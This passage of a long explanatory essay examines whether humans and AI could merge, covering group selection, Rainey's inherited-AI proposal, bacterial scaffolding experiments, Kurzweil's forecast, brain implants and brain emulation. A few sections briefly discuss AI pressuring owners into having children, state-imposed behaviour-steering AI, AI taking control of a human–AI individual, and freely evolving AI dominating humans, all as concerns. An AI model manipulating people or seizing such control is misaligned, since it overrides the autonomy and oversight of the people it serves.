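| Offspring per non-helper | 5 | 2 |
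| Helpers among the offspring | 32 of 42 | 2 of 18 |

The share of helpers falls in both groups, from 80% to 76% in A and from 20% to 11% in B. Yet their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 57%, because group A leaves more than twice as many offspring as group B. In the equation, selection between groups contributes +0.36 and selection within them −0.16, for a total of +0.20. Dividing this by the average number of offspring, three, gives a rise of 0.067, or about seven percentage points.

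Selection can act between groups only if the groups differ. If both groups had started with five helpers, the term for selection between groups would have been zero and helpers could only have declined, however useful their substance was. Selection inside a group also continues after the group has become a unit. *The first major transition* (2026), a paper on the origin of life, describes selection at the lower level as partly suppressed but never eliminated. Cancer is an example of this in animals.

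### Ecological scaffolding

Explanations of these transitions easily become circular. Reproduction by a whole group is complicated, and the obvious explanation for it is selection among groups, but groups cannot undergo that kind of selection until they can reproduce. To avoid this circularity, Rainey proposes "ecological scaffolding", in which the surroundings supply the variation, reproduction and heredity that the groups lack.

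He illustrates the idea with a pond where microbes have used up most of the oxygen below the surface. A cell that settles on a reed at the surface can grow well, and its descendants form a mat around the reed. Eventually the mat becomes too heavy and collapses. A cell from another mat then drifts to the empty reed and starts a new mat. The spacing of the reeds keeps the mats separate, and each new mat resembles its parent because it grew from one of the parent's cells.

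None of the cells has evolved to live in a group, but selection now acts on mats. Cells that grow fast and build weak mats lose in the long run to cells that grow more slowly and make stronger glue. With time the mats may evolve their own life cycle, in which some cells build and others disperse. Researchers have seen such life cycles evolve in laboratory populations. A mat that controlled its own reproduction would no longer depend on the spacing of the reeds.

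### Red and green bacteria

Rainey's colleagues Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell built a scaffold for two strains of bacteria that stood in for unrelated partners. Both strains were *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and differed only in a fluorescent protein, which made one red and the other green. A community with equal numbers of each looked yellow. Rogers and McConnell filled the central 60 wells of a plastic plate with equal mixtures and let the bacteria grow.

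Every 48 hours they measured the colour of each community, kept the 30 closest to yellow and discarded the other 30. They put two samples of about 100 cells from each remaining community into separate fresh wells, which brought the number of communities back to 60. They did this for 35 cycles, or about ten weeks. A control experiment followed the same procedure, except that they chose the 30 surviving communities at random.

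In the control, green took over every community because green cells grew faster than red ones. In the other experiment, yellow communities persisted to the end, so selection between communities had outweighed the advantage of green cells within them. The control is well designed for showing this because its communities also varied, reproduced and passed on their colour. The only difference was that colour did not affect which communities reproduced.

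The two strains did not merge. The experimenters kept the colour steady by discarding communities that strayed from it. Even without green's advantage, a random sample of 100 cells from an evenly mixed community would typically differ from an even split by about five percentage points. Rainey expects that longer selection would favour bacteria that kept the balance themselves. He imagines that only one in ten offspring communities closely resembles its parent, until a mutant red cell appears that interacts more with green cells and raises the figure to half. Communities with the mutant would soon replace the rest. In mathematical models, communities did evolve such interactions and kept resembling their parents after the modellers removed the scaffold, but for the bacteria this was still a prediction.

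### Children who inherit their parents' AI

In Rainey's human example, a law takes the place of the plate and the pipettes. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. The AI on personal devices also varies, because it learns from each user, but it does not reproduce. Under the law, everyone would have an AI, as in the implant case, and the AI would reproduce by being copied from parents to each child.

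The human and the AI would then form a pair that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits. If an AI helped the members of one family stay healthy, find partners and raise children, more of the next generation would inherit copies of it. Parents already do something like this when they hand down a phone with its apps and subscriptions.

Rainey suggests that a child should inherit a copy of only one parent's AI, just as mitochondria pass down from one parent. If mitochondria came from both parents, the two sets could conflict in ways that harmed the child, and harmful mutations would spread unchecked. Two inherited AIs might similarly compete for space on a child's device, and the winner might not be the one that served the child better.

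Selection on these pairs would favour whatever left the most surviving children. Under Rainey's rule, an AI that made its owner wise and contented but childless would leave no copies, while one that pressured its owner into having six children could leave six. People who hope that a merger would improve human life therefore cannot rely on natural selection to bring that about.

### Three ways to combine humans and AI

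Rainey and Hochberg described a different future in a 2025 opinion piece in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its opening, reprinted by Bownds (2025) in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, describes an AI that is spread across the globe and does not replicate, yet functions as a single system. It would advise people and mediate between them, both learning from humanity and shaping it. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, humans in this future could reproduce and supply energy while AI served as the informational hub. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partner, careers and access to education.

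Those signs are evidence of influence and dependence, which fall well short of a new individual. People also depend on electricity, and the grid affects how they live, but people and the grid do not reproduce as a unit. Rainey and Hochberg think it is hard to predict how adaptive such a transition would be (Santa Fe Institute, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, 2025).

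*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) returns the focus to reproduction. "Autogenic" refers to transitions that begin inside a lineage, when something the lineage has produced becomes part of a new individual. AI would be such a product, unlike the ancestor of the mitochondrion. Most things that living lineages produce never become part of a new individual. A duplicated gene remains part of the existing organism, and tools and languages change how people evolve without forming new individuals with them. Occasionally a product becomes a separate lineage, as with some cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, which pass from animal to animal and evolve through their own mutations and natural selection.

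Rainey describes three routes by which humans and AI might become a single individual. One starts from the shared AI of the 2025 article, which persists and accumulates improvements through retraining, much as Lamarck thought animals passed on traits they had acquired. Rainey says that today's large language models broadly fit this description. Such a system could act as a scaffold by changing which people have children. But the combination of humanity and a shared AI has no offspring. If there is only one such combination, selection cannot act on it, and if there are several, they still need to produce others like themselves. Rainey considers a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI, but even then the combination would largely fall short of what he counts as a full evolutionary individual.

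AI systems might also begin to reproduce and evolve on their own, and then form partnerships with humans. This would most resemble the origin of the complex cell, including the danger that the partners' interests diverge. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry (abstract in The Living Library, *Evolvable AI*) distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that they had overstated how close dangerous AI evolution is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer partly with the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying affordable measures against serious harm. This principle gives a reason to prepare but does not show that the danger is near.

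The remaining route is the inherited AI of Rainey's 2023 article, which he now considers the clearest candidate. Each human–AI pair would descend from earlier pairs. *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) stresses that he is not predicting this, and announced a workshop on the topic in Plön, Germany, for November 2026.

Another group of researchers had met that September at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems in New Mexico. The institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* reports that they discussed whether biological mergers could be a useful model for relations between humans and AI, and that they plan a position paper. James Evans, one of the organisers, called the approach "promising". Google, which has an interest in how people answer the question, paid for part of the meeting and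 employs two of its four organisers.

### Would human–AI pairs evolve?

Inherited AI would work as Rainey describes only if pairs differed in ways that lasted. Many people use the same few models, so two neighbours may have the same AI except for what it has stored about each of them. These differences could be passed on, but they would also have to affect how many children people had. Otherwise the term for selection between pairs would be close to zero, as it was for the two groups with equal numbers of helpers, and selection would keep acting on human genes much as it does now.

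Companies also update their models, and one update can change millions of pairs at once. The simple form of the Price equation leaves this out because it assumes exact copying. The full equation adds a term for differences between what parents have and what their offspring receive, and updates would fall under that term. If AI changed mainly through updates, engineers would shape the pairs far more than natural selection would.

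A related difficulty is that companies replace models within months, while human generations take 25 to 30 years, so 35 cycles of selection on families would last about a thousand years. A mismatch in speed does not rule out a transition, since the bacteria in the wells also divided many times between rounds of selection on communities. But green cells gained on red ones during those intervals. Over one human generation, an AI might go through dozens of versions, each favoured by its makers or users for some reason other than how many children its owner will have. Makers might favour an AI that kept people online for longer, for example, even if it reduced the birth rate.

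AI can also spread between families. In his comparison with the microbiome, Rainey says that humans and the microbes that live in and on them would evolve as units if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and never picked up others. A device that downloads anything from outside the family does not meet this condition. In his 2026 article, he accepts that culture spreads quickly between groups through social learning, and AI may spread similarly. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares how AI might take over useful code from other systems to how bacteria acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria. An AI that can move to new families depends little on its present owners having children, just as a flu virus does not depend on its host having any.

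The law could forbid all this by requiring children to keep the AI they inherited, but parents would have good reasons to break it. Few would want their daughter to rely on a 30-year-old system when her classmates had the latest one. Rainey rejects a fraternal transition among humans because individuals would abandon rules that disadvantage them unless someone kept enforcing those rules, and his own proposal seems open to the same objection. He expects selection to make humans more dependent on their AI until the law is no longer necessary. But that dependence would tie the human and AI lines of descent together only if people needed the copy they inherited. Someone who could not manage without an AI might do perfectly well with a different one, just as a driver who is lost without satellite navigation can buy a new device.

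The transition Rainey describes is possible, but it looks unlikely in families unless a state strictly enforced it for many generations. The bacterial experiment gives it limited support because the experimenters prevented migration between the wells, used partners that changed at similar speeds and never let a community opt out.

### Businesses that reproduce

Businesses might avoid some of these problems. They vary and compete, but they seldom produce new businesses that closely resemble them, partly because training staff and transferring a way of working is expensive. Rainey suggests that AI could change this. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site and hire people to work with it. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that most reliably produced others like themselves.

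In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt argues that AI agents could copy an organisation's structure while new employees filled the roles that needed humans, and that working closely together would give both humans and AI advantages they could not get otherwise. The argument is theoretical, and Schönfeldt calls the results preliminary. Still, such businesses could reproduce in months without a law requiring it.

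A new business would inherit its AI from its parent business but recruit people born and raised elsewhere, so human genes would not pass down through the business. Rainey expects businesses to select, train or keep people according to how well they comply with AI-run routines. If AI learned to do the remaining human jobs, a business could stop hiring people and its line would continue, which would be succession.

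### One individual without one mind

David Krakauer and colleagues define an individual as a system that carries information from its past into its future, without requiring it to reproduce. Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) use this definition in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* They model a user, an AI and the user's surroundings as three players in a game with an element of chance. Each player can be in one of two states. The user knows a lot or a little about a task, the AI is strong or weak, and the surroundings are complex or simple. In each round the user sends a prompt, the AI replies, and the states may change. A simulated user learns by trial and error which prompts work best, and Hu-Bolz and Stovold average the results over 50 runs.

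One of Hu-Bolz and Stovold's measures is mutual information, which is how much knowing the state of one player reduces uncertainty about the other. It stayed high when the AI influenced the user strongly but itself changed slowly, which they interpret as the two operating as a cohesive unit. In another setting, where the user hardly responded to the AI and the AI's state depended mainly on its own previous state, mutual information peaked early and then fell. Transfer entropy, their measure of the direction of influence, showed that the user affected the AI a great deal but was hardly affected by it, behaviour they call parasitic.

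The label "parasitic" is doubtful, because a parasite harms its host, and a one-way flow of information need not harm anyone, as when a portrait painter studies a sitter. Hu-Bolz and Stovold begin with a more worrying scenario, in which a person relies on AI so much that it becomes harder and harder to find things out without it. But in the simulation they call parasitic, the AI barely influences the user, so the simulation does not show this loss of ability. They acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the model with data from real people. Even a pair that fully met their standard would not be a unit of natural selection unless it left offspring.

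Shi distinguishes evolutionary individuals from cognitive ones. An evolutionary individual is a unit on which selection acts. A cognitive individual maintains and revises a connected set of memories and ideas, which it can use for many purposes. Many biological collectives are units of selection without being minds in this sense. A cognitive individual can also exist without being a unit of selection. For example, a childless woman might share so much of her memory and reasoning with an AI that the two thought as one, but their merger would end with her death.

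Families with inherited AI might therefore become new evolutionary individuals while each member still thought privately. The transition could happen without anyone noticing, because it would be a change in what reproduces and what selection favours. It would also not give the combined being a wiser mind that could look after its human part.

### The human part after a transition

Rainey writes that in every known transition, the parts have gradually lost autonomy. Genes in a chromosome no longer replicate independently, and most of an animal's cells do not pass genes to its offspring, as eggs and sperm do. If humans completed such a transition with AI, they would survive but no longer reproduce independently. A couple might be physically unable to raise a child without an inherited AI, or the system might decide when they could have a child.

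Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many past transitions the parts lost their autonomy and the result was still a more complex and stable form of organisation. But a stable whole can harm its parts. Animal bodies routinely kill their own cells, which is acceptable largely because a cell has no life of its own to lose in the way a person does. *Cognition spaces* (2026) also considers human–AI pairs as a possible new unit of selection, and warns that the pressures on them could become "increasingly opaque to human values".

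Humans could end up subordinate, as the mitochondrion did, even though they came first. Rainey argues that selection on a human–AI individual would not depend on which part had made the other. Control would tend to go to the part best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information, which might well be the AI.

People with power could exploit the arrangement much sooner than natural selection could reshape it. In his 2023 article, Rainey worries that states, or cultural and religious groups, would interfere with what parents pass on. In the worst case, they would make every family carry algorithms that steer behaviour towards the group's goals. Children would receive these along with their parents' advice and memories, and might struggle to tell them apart. Rainey doubts that inherited information could ever be free of outside influence. The Max Planck Institute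 for Evolutionary Biology reported that he wanted the public to know what a symbiosis with AI might involve.

Controlling how AI reproduces may make this problem worse. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want humans to keep "absolute and complete" centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, because AI that evolved freely might replace or dominate humans. Such control could prevent AI from becoming a rival lineage. But if children inherited AI from their parents, whoever held that control would also decide which AI every child inherited.

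## Kurzweil's forecast and the technology it needs

Rainey's human–AI pairs would need many generations to become a new kind of individual. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and AI researcher at Google, expects engineers to merge people with AI by 2045. Lovelock rejected this forecast, which relies mainly on the falling price of computing.

### Four premises

Kurzweil made his argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept its main forecast dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He defines the Singularity as a change in human abilities so deep that life afterwards is unrecognisable. His argument has four premises.

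1. Computing grows cheaper exponentially, and will continue to.
2. AI reaches human level by 2029.
3. In the 2030s, tiny devices link the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles language and planning, to computers outside the body.
4. The computers go on improving while the brain stays much the same, so by 2045 most of a person's thinking is non-biological.

Kurzweil defends exponential growth with his law of accelerating returns, which holds that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. Any one technology eventually reaches its limits, but another then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. The physicist Paul Davies objected that exponential growth never lasts. Kurzweil agrees that there is a limit, but calculates that it lies far beyond what his forecast needs.

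The fourth premise follows quickly from the others. Suppose that in 2035 a woman's link gives her as much computing power outside her head as inside it, and that the outside part doubles every year. By 2045 it would be 1,024 times as powerful as her brain and make up 99.9% of the total. But this is 99.9% of her thinking only if the outside computing counts as her thinking. A company director with a thousand employees does not think their thoughts, and whether the woman is more like a director or a larger mind depends on the link.

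### The record on computing and AI

Kurzweil put the brain's capacity at 10^16 calculations a second and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing by around 2020. Nvidia launched its RTX 5090 graphics card in 2025 at $1,999. According to Nvidia, the card performs about 3.4 × 10^15 operations a second with the low-precision numbers that AI can use, and about 10^14 with more precise ones. Even at the higher figure, $1,000 bought only about a sixth of the computing Kurzweil had predicted, five years after his date. A delay of that size matters little for a forecast for 2045. The brain's capacity is a bigger source of uncertainty, since other estimates differ from his by factors of a thousand or more.

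Kurzweil's date for AI looks even better. In 2005 he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by 2029. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. Those conversations lasted five minutes, while a bet Kurzweil made on the question requires two-hour interviews. Even so, AI now outperforms experts at many kinds of intellectual work, and 2029 may prove to be a cautious date.

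But Kurzweil was wrong about how AI would advance. He accepted that cheap computing would not be enough, and expected researchers to learn the rest from the brain. He predicted that microscopic robots would scan living brains from the inside during the 2020s, and that the scans would contribute to a working model of human intelligence by the middle of that decade. Instead, engineers trained large neural networks on text and images, with little help from brain scans. The neuroscientist David Linden had doubted that the robots would fit in the tiny spaces between brain cells.

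AI came from training on text, so we can infer very little from its success about when anyone will be able to link a neocortex to a computer. If it had come from robots that could move around a living brain and record its cells, much of the equipment for a merger would have arrived with it.

### How electrodes read and write

A brain–computer interface passes signals between a brain and a computer. The most precise ones use electrodes inside the brain. When a neuron fires, charged particles cross its membrane and change the voltage around it for about a thousandth of a second. An electrode within about a tenth of a millimetre can detect this change.

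The best-known implant comes from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Its first patient was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident and used a stick in his mouth to work a screen. Vance's *The Merge* describes Arbaugh's operation in January 2024, in which a surgeon removed a circular piece of skull and a robot sewed fine threads into the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement. The implant is the size of a quarter and has 1,024 electrodes spread over 64 threads. It sends what they detect wirelessly to a computer.

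The computer then has to learn what the signals mean. Typically, the patient watches a cursor move on a screen and tries to move a hand along with it. Software works out how the firing at each electrode changes with the direction of the attempted movement. It can then infer the intended movement from the firing and steer the cursor accordingly.

Kurzweil's link would have to write to the brain as well as read from it, and writing is much less developed. An electrode writes by delivering a small pulse of current that makes nearby neurons fire. Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve this way, usually with about two dozen electrodes or fewer, and more than a million people have received one. Pulses in the brain itself can produce flashes of light or a feeling of touch on a finger. But a pulse excites whichever neurons are close, and nobody knows which ones to excite to give a person the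 contents of a book they have not read.

### What patients can do

More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's trials by November 2026, when the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. The implant remains experimental, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. It gives patients another way to control machines but does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech. The machines include computers, smartphones and robotic arms, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*.

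Early Neuralink patients controlled a cursor with only some of their electrodes working. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10–15% worked in Arbaugh's implant. He could still control a cursor, which is encouraging for patients but also shows that controlling a cursor takes little information.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) follows Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He can think clearly but has great difficulty speaking. The team's earlier paper, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, describes his implant, which has 256 electrodes in four small arrays. When Harrell tries to speak, software estimates which speech sounds he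 is attempting, and a language model assembles them into likely words. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic copy of his old voice reads them aloud.

On the first day, after half an hour of training, the system was 99.6% accurate with a vocabulary of 50 words. On the second day the researchers increased the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and accuracy was 90.2%. They later taught Harrell's caregivers to set the system up without them. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that he used it for more than 3,800 hours over almost 23 months, for conversations, video calls and messages. He rated 79% of more than 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct, and was able to correct another 13%. His average speed was 56 words a minute, according to Nature Asia, and in structured tests the system got more than 99% of words right. The gap between the tests and his daily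 use is a reason to be cautious about results that come only from a laboratory.

Another group built an implant for typing. Two people with paralysis attempted the finger movements they would make on an ordinary keyboard, and software turned their brain signals into letters. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that 30 sentences were enough to calibrate the system, and that one participant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. The research paper, *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), adds that a language model improved the decoding by using the preceding text to predict what came next.

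These implants restore or partly replace a lost ability. Harrell depends on his for fluent speech, and it would have nothing to decode without him, so the two have arguably merged in the limited sense that a patient and a pacemaker have. But his thinking still happens in his brain. The language model comes closest to taking part in it, because it helps choose his words, but he can correct it, so the choice remains his. The merger that Kurzweil forecasts would require a computer to take part in remembering, reasoning and deciding, in people who had not lost any ability.

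### Interfaces without electrodes

Few healthy people would accept skull surgery just to move a cursor faster, so several companies are looking for ways to reach the brain without it. Kurzweil joined one of them, Subsense, as an adviser in September 2026. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, explains that Subsense plans for users to inhale charged nanoparticles, which would travel from the nose into the brain. A cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to stimulate neurons in chosen areas or read their activity.

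Subsense's technology is the closest to the devices in Kurzweil's third premise, and it is at a very early stage. The company has raised $27 million and run some experiments on mice, but the cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. Oreskovic thinks the technology is years away, if it ever leaves the laboratory. Subsense hopes to sell it for medical use before offering a consumer version.

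Ultrasound is another possibility. Active neurons receive more blood, and ultrasound waves scatter off red blood cells, so a scanner can follow brain activity indirectly by mapping blood flow. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), by Aleph, a company working on this method, presents a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. Aleph says the physics would allow a million separate measurements across the brain, each covering less than a millimetre. But images of blood flow fall far short of recording thought, because a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons and blood flow takes seconds to respond to them.

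Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, also plans to use ultrasound. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised about $250 million from investors including OpenAI. The company wants to connect to neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to avoid implants in brain tissue. One of its founders, the engineer Mikhail Shapiro, is known for getting cells to make gas-filled proteins that ultrasound can detect. In principle, such molecules could make the activity of particular cells visible from outside. At its launch, Merge Labs described a research programme but did not yet have a device.

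### Ten bits a second

A better interface might not help much if people themselves are slow. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist makes ten keystrokes a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister found roughly similar rates in speech, video games and memory contests.

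The same method gives a rough comparison between implants and ordinary communication, counting five characters to a word.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with an implant | 22 | 2 |
| Speaking with an implant | 56 | 5 |
| Fast typing by hand | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13 |

Researchers score cursors differently. The user clicks on one target after another in a grid, and the score is

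bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds

where N is the number of possible targets. In a grid of 900 squares each correct click is worth 9.8 bits, so one a second gives a score of nearly 10. In 2017 the best of three patients in a Stanford study reached 3.7. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), relaying an update from Neuralink, puts people using a mouse at 8 to 10 and says that one Neuralink participant passed 10 within his first week.

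That is a great success for the participant, and it also fits Zheng and Meister's estimate. His implant bypasses the spinal cord, the muscles and the hand, yet he selects targets only about as fast as someone using a mouse, so the hand was apparently not what held people back. Musk hopes that implants will let people communicate with AI much faster. Zheng and Meister likewise predict that his brain would exchange information with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would do just as well.

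The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei has pointed out that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does, including the unconscious signals that keep people upright and let them recover from a stumble. He is right that including these signals would give a much higher rate for the nervous system as a whole, but the extra information would be of little use to someone who wanted to discuss a problem with an AI.

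Machines can also collect more information from a brain than its owner could say. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports that the company's implant, a rival device, collects more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. But the speed of a conversation with an AI depends on how fast a person can decide what to send, and a better implant does not speed up that decision.

The most promising reply for Kurzweil is that a merger would work more like the connection between the two halves of the brain than like a conversation. About 200 million nerve fibres join the halves, and neither has to turn its activity into behaviour before the other can use it. If a computer could join in this internal signalling, the limit on behaviour would not apply.

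This reply makes the engineering far harder. Going from 1,024 electrodes to 200 million channels takes between 17 and 18 doublings, so reaching 200 million by 2045 would mean doubling about every 13 months. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate the count would reach 200 million in the middle of the next century. Newer methods have beaten the old trend, and a mind might need fewer connections than the halves of a brain have. But Kurzweil's forecast requires the number of connections to grow roughly as fast as computer chips improve, and falling chip prices do not make that happen.

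### What a screen already provides

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that healthy people would gain little from implants. Surgery carries a risk of infection and bleeding, and a computer outside the body can provide most of the same benefits and is easier to upgrade. The eye already sends the brain about ten million bits a second, and the brain has a large visual system to interpret them. Sending more data would not make a person understand faster unless the parts of the brain responsible for understanding were also improved.

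Kurzweil answers that external devices are the obstacle. At the Subsense event, he described smartphones as a barrier that slows people's access to AI and said the aim was to merge them with the brain. Taking out a phone and typing does waste time, but removing that delay would not address Bostrom's main point. Someone who asks an AI for a proof can have it on the screen in moments and then spend a week trying to follow it.

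Bostrom also argued that brains, unlike computers, have no common format. Each person's neurons come to represent a concept, such as a dog, in a way that depends on that person's experience. Before loading a concept into a brain, a computer would have to learn how that particular brain stores it. Current decoders do learn to read individual patients, and the typing implant was calibrated with 30 sentences, which suggests that this can be quick. But attempted finger movements are much easier to decode, because the researchers know which movement the patient is trying to make. Nobody can give the software the correct answers for a person's half-formed ideas.

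His objection is strong against the devices of the next few decades, but weaker against a device that added new neural machinery, such as an artificial memory that a person could use as easily as their natural one. Bostrom allowed that something like this might be possible in principle, but thought AI would probably arrive sooner.

### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would avoid the problem of linking the brain to a computer by moving the whole mind into the computer, producing an upload. An upload is not a merger in the sense used here, but Kurzweil expects people to reach much the same state gradually, as implants take over more of their thinking. In 2005 he predicted that the technology for uploading would exist by 2040.

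The usual plan starts with a preserved brain. Technicians cut it into slices thousands of times thinner than a millimetre and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images, traces every nerve fibre through them and marks the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. The result is a wiring map, or connectome. Programmers then give each simulated neuron a rule for when it fires, give each synapse a strength, and connect the simulation to a real or virtual body.

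Scientists completed the first wiring map of a whole nervous system in 1986, for a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, released in 2025, has about 166,000 neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many. The images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex fill 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole brain has a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres.

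Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly map into a simulation in 2024. Each simulated neuron adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. When they activated the neurons that sense sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons would help extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. This is impressive for such a crude model, and it shows that wiring accounts for a good deal of simple behaviour. But the simulated neurons did not learn, and the model left out the hormones and other chemicals that change how a real fly behaves when it is hungry or frightened.

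In 2025 a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to run a larger simulation, of about nine million neurons in a mouse's cortex. An upload of a person would have to preserve what that person had learned, but the team built this simulation from general data about cell types and how they tend to connect. It therefore models a typical mouse cortex and preserves nothing that any particular mouse had learned.

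The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and colleagues, divides brain emulation into recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections and simulating them. Mapping has advanced furthest. Scientists have had the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* for 40 years and still cannot reproduce all its behaviour, partly because a map of connections does not show how strong they are. Measuring their strength requires recordings of living animals, and nobody can yet record more than a small fraction of the neurons in a human brain. More computing power would speed up the simulation but would not provide the missing recordings.

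### Solé's constraints

Ricard Solé, who studies complex systems in Barcelona, doubts that this kind of future will arrive. *Rise of the humanbot* (Solé, 2017) argues that evolutionary and structural constraints might rule out most or all of the familiar predictions, including immortality, implants that expand the mind and intelligent machines. Solé doesn't describe the constraints in detail. Progress in AI has since made his doubts about intelligent machines outdated, which is some reason to discount his other doubts.

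Zheng and Meister suggest that the earliest brains evolved to steer animals towards food and away from predators, so they had to follow one path at a time. Human thought may have inherited this limit, following only one line of reasoning at a time. If this hypothesis is right, a faster link between brain and computer would deliver more information to a brain that could still attend to only one thing. Cheaper computing would not remove that limit, though engineers could try to get round it.

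Solé thinks a different kind of merger, one without an implant, is more likely. He imagines a person with dementia who lives for years with a robot that can talk and learn. The robot stores stories about the person's family and repeats them when the person forgets. Eventually some memories exist only in the robot, which may have got them wrong or given them too much weight. The person relearns the robot's version, and decisions begin to depend on it. Solé calls the pair a "humanbot" and warns that the person might end up with something like another person's mind.

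His example is a good reason to think that a rate of 10 bits a second does not rule out a merger. At that rate, 16 waking hours a day add up to about 210 million bits a year, enough for some 40 million words. Slow exchanges can therefore reshape a mind if they go on for long enough, especially a mind that is losing its memories. A healthy person would be much harder to reshape, and could usually notice when the robot was wrong.

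*Cognition spaces*, which Solé co-wrote, is more open to implants. It lists future brain–computer interfaces among "integrated hybrids", in which perception and decisions are spread across the person and the machine. A close connection could let the person correct the machine's mistakes sooner. But if the person stopped checking, perhaps because they were isolated or the machine always agreed with them, the connection would amplify mistakes, and its speed would make the merger more dangerous.

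### Has AI outrun the link?

AI has clearly progressed faster than the technology for joining it to brains. AI is on or ahead of Kurzweil's schedule, while the kind of device he expects in the 2030s is still being tested on mice. People with the best implants communicate about as fast as a healthy person or more slowly, and the largest brain anyone has completely mapped is a fly's.

Kurzweil could reply that AI will close the gap by designing better interfaces. The speech and typing implants already rely on language models, and a much more capable AI might find a way to reach neurons that no engineer has thought of. But researchers would still have to test the device in people and wait to see whether it harmed them. Neuralink took eight years from its founding to its first patient, and nearly three more to reach a pivotal trial. Harrell's study needed almost two years to show that one man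 could use his implant at home. Healthy volunteers would have less to gain than these patients, so regulators would probably ask for stronger evidence of safety.

The forecast for 2045 could still come true, but its parts are unlikely to arrive together. If AI reaches human level by 2029, people will probably live alongside it for at least a decade with no faster connection to it than their eyes, ears and hands.

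## Merging in order to keep up with machines

Kurzweil mostly presents merger as an improvement that people will want, but others recommend it as a precaution. They argue that machines will soon surpass any unaided human, that people who fall behind will lose control of events or become irrelevant, and that merging would let people keep up.

Someone who dreads an implant could still accept this argument and conclude that everyone needs one, much as a government that hates war may enlarge its army because its neighbour has. But AI may surpass people well before implants let anyone merge with it.

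### Altman's and Musk's case

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published the best-known version of the argument in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He thought superhuman AI was bound to arrive unless people destroyed themselves first. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so a merger was "probably our best-case scenario". He hoped for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, he thought, humanity might be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.

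Altman thought merging could mean putting electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He believed it had already begun, with phones directing what people do and search engines determining what they think. These examples weaken his case, because someone whose phone directs their actions has already lost some of the control that merging was supposed to protect.

Altman's point about conflict also depends on every person and every powerful AI joining a single team. If only some joined, merged people, unmerged people and machines with no human part might all want the same land and energy.

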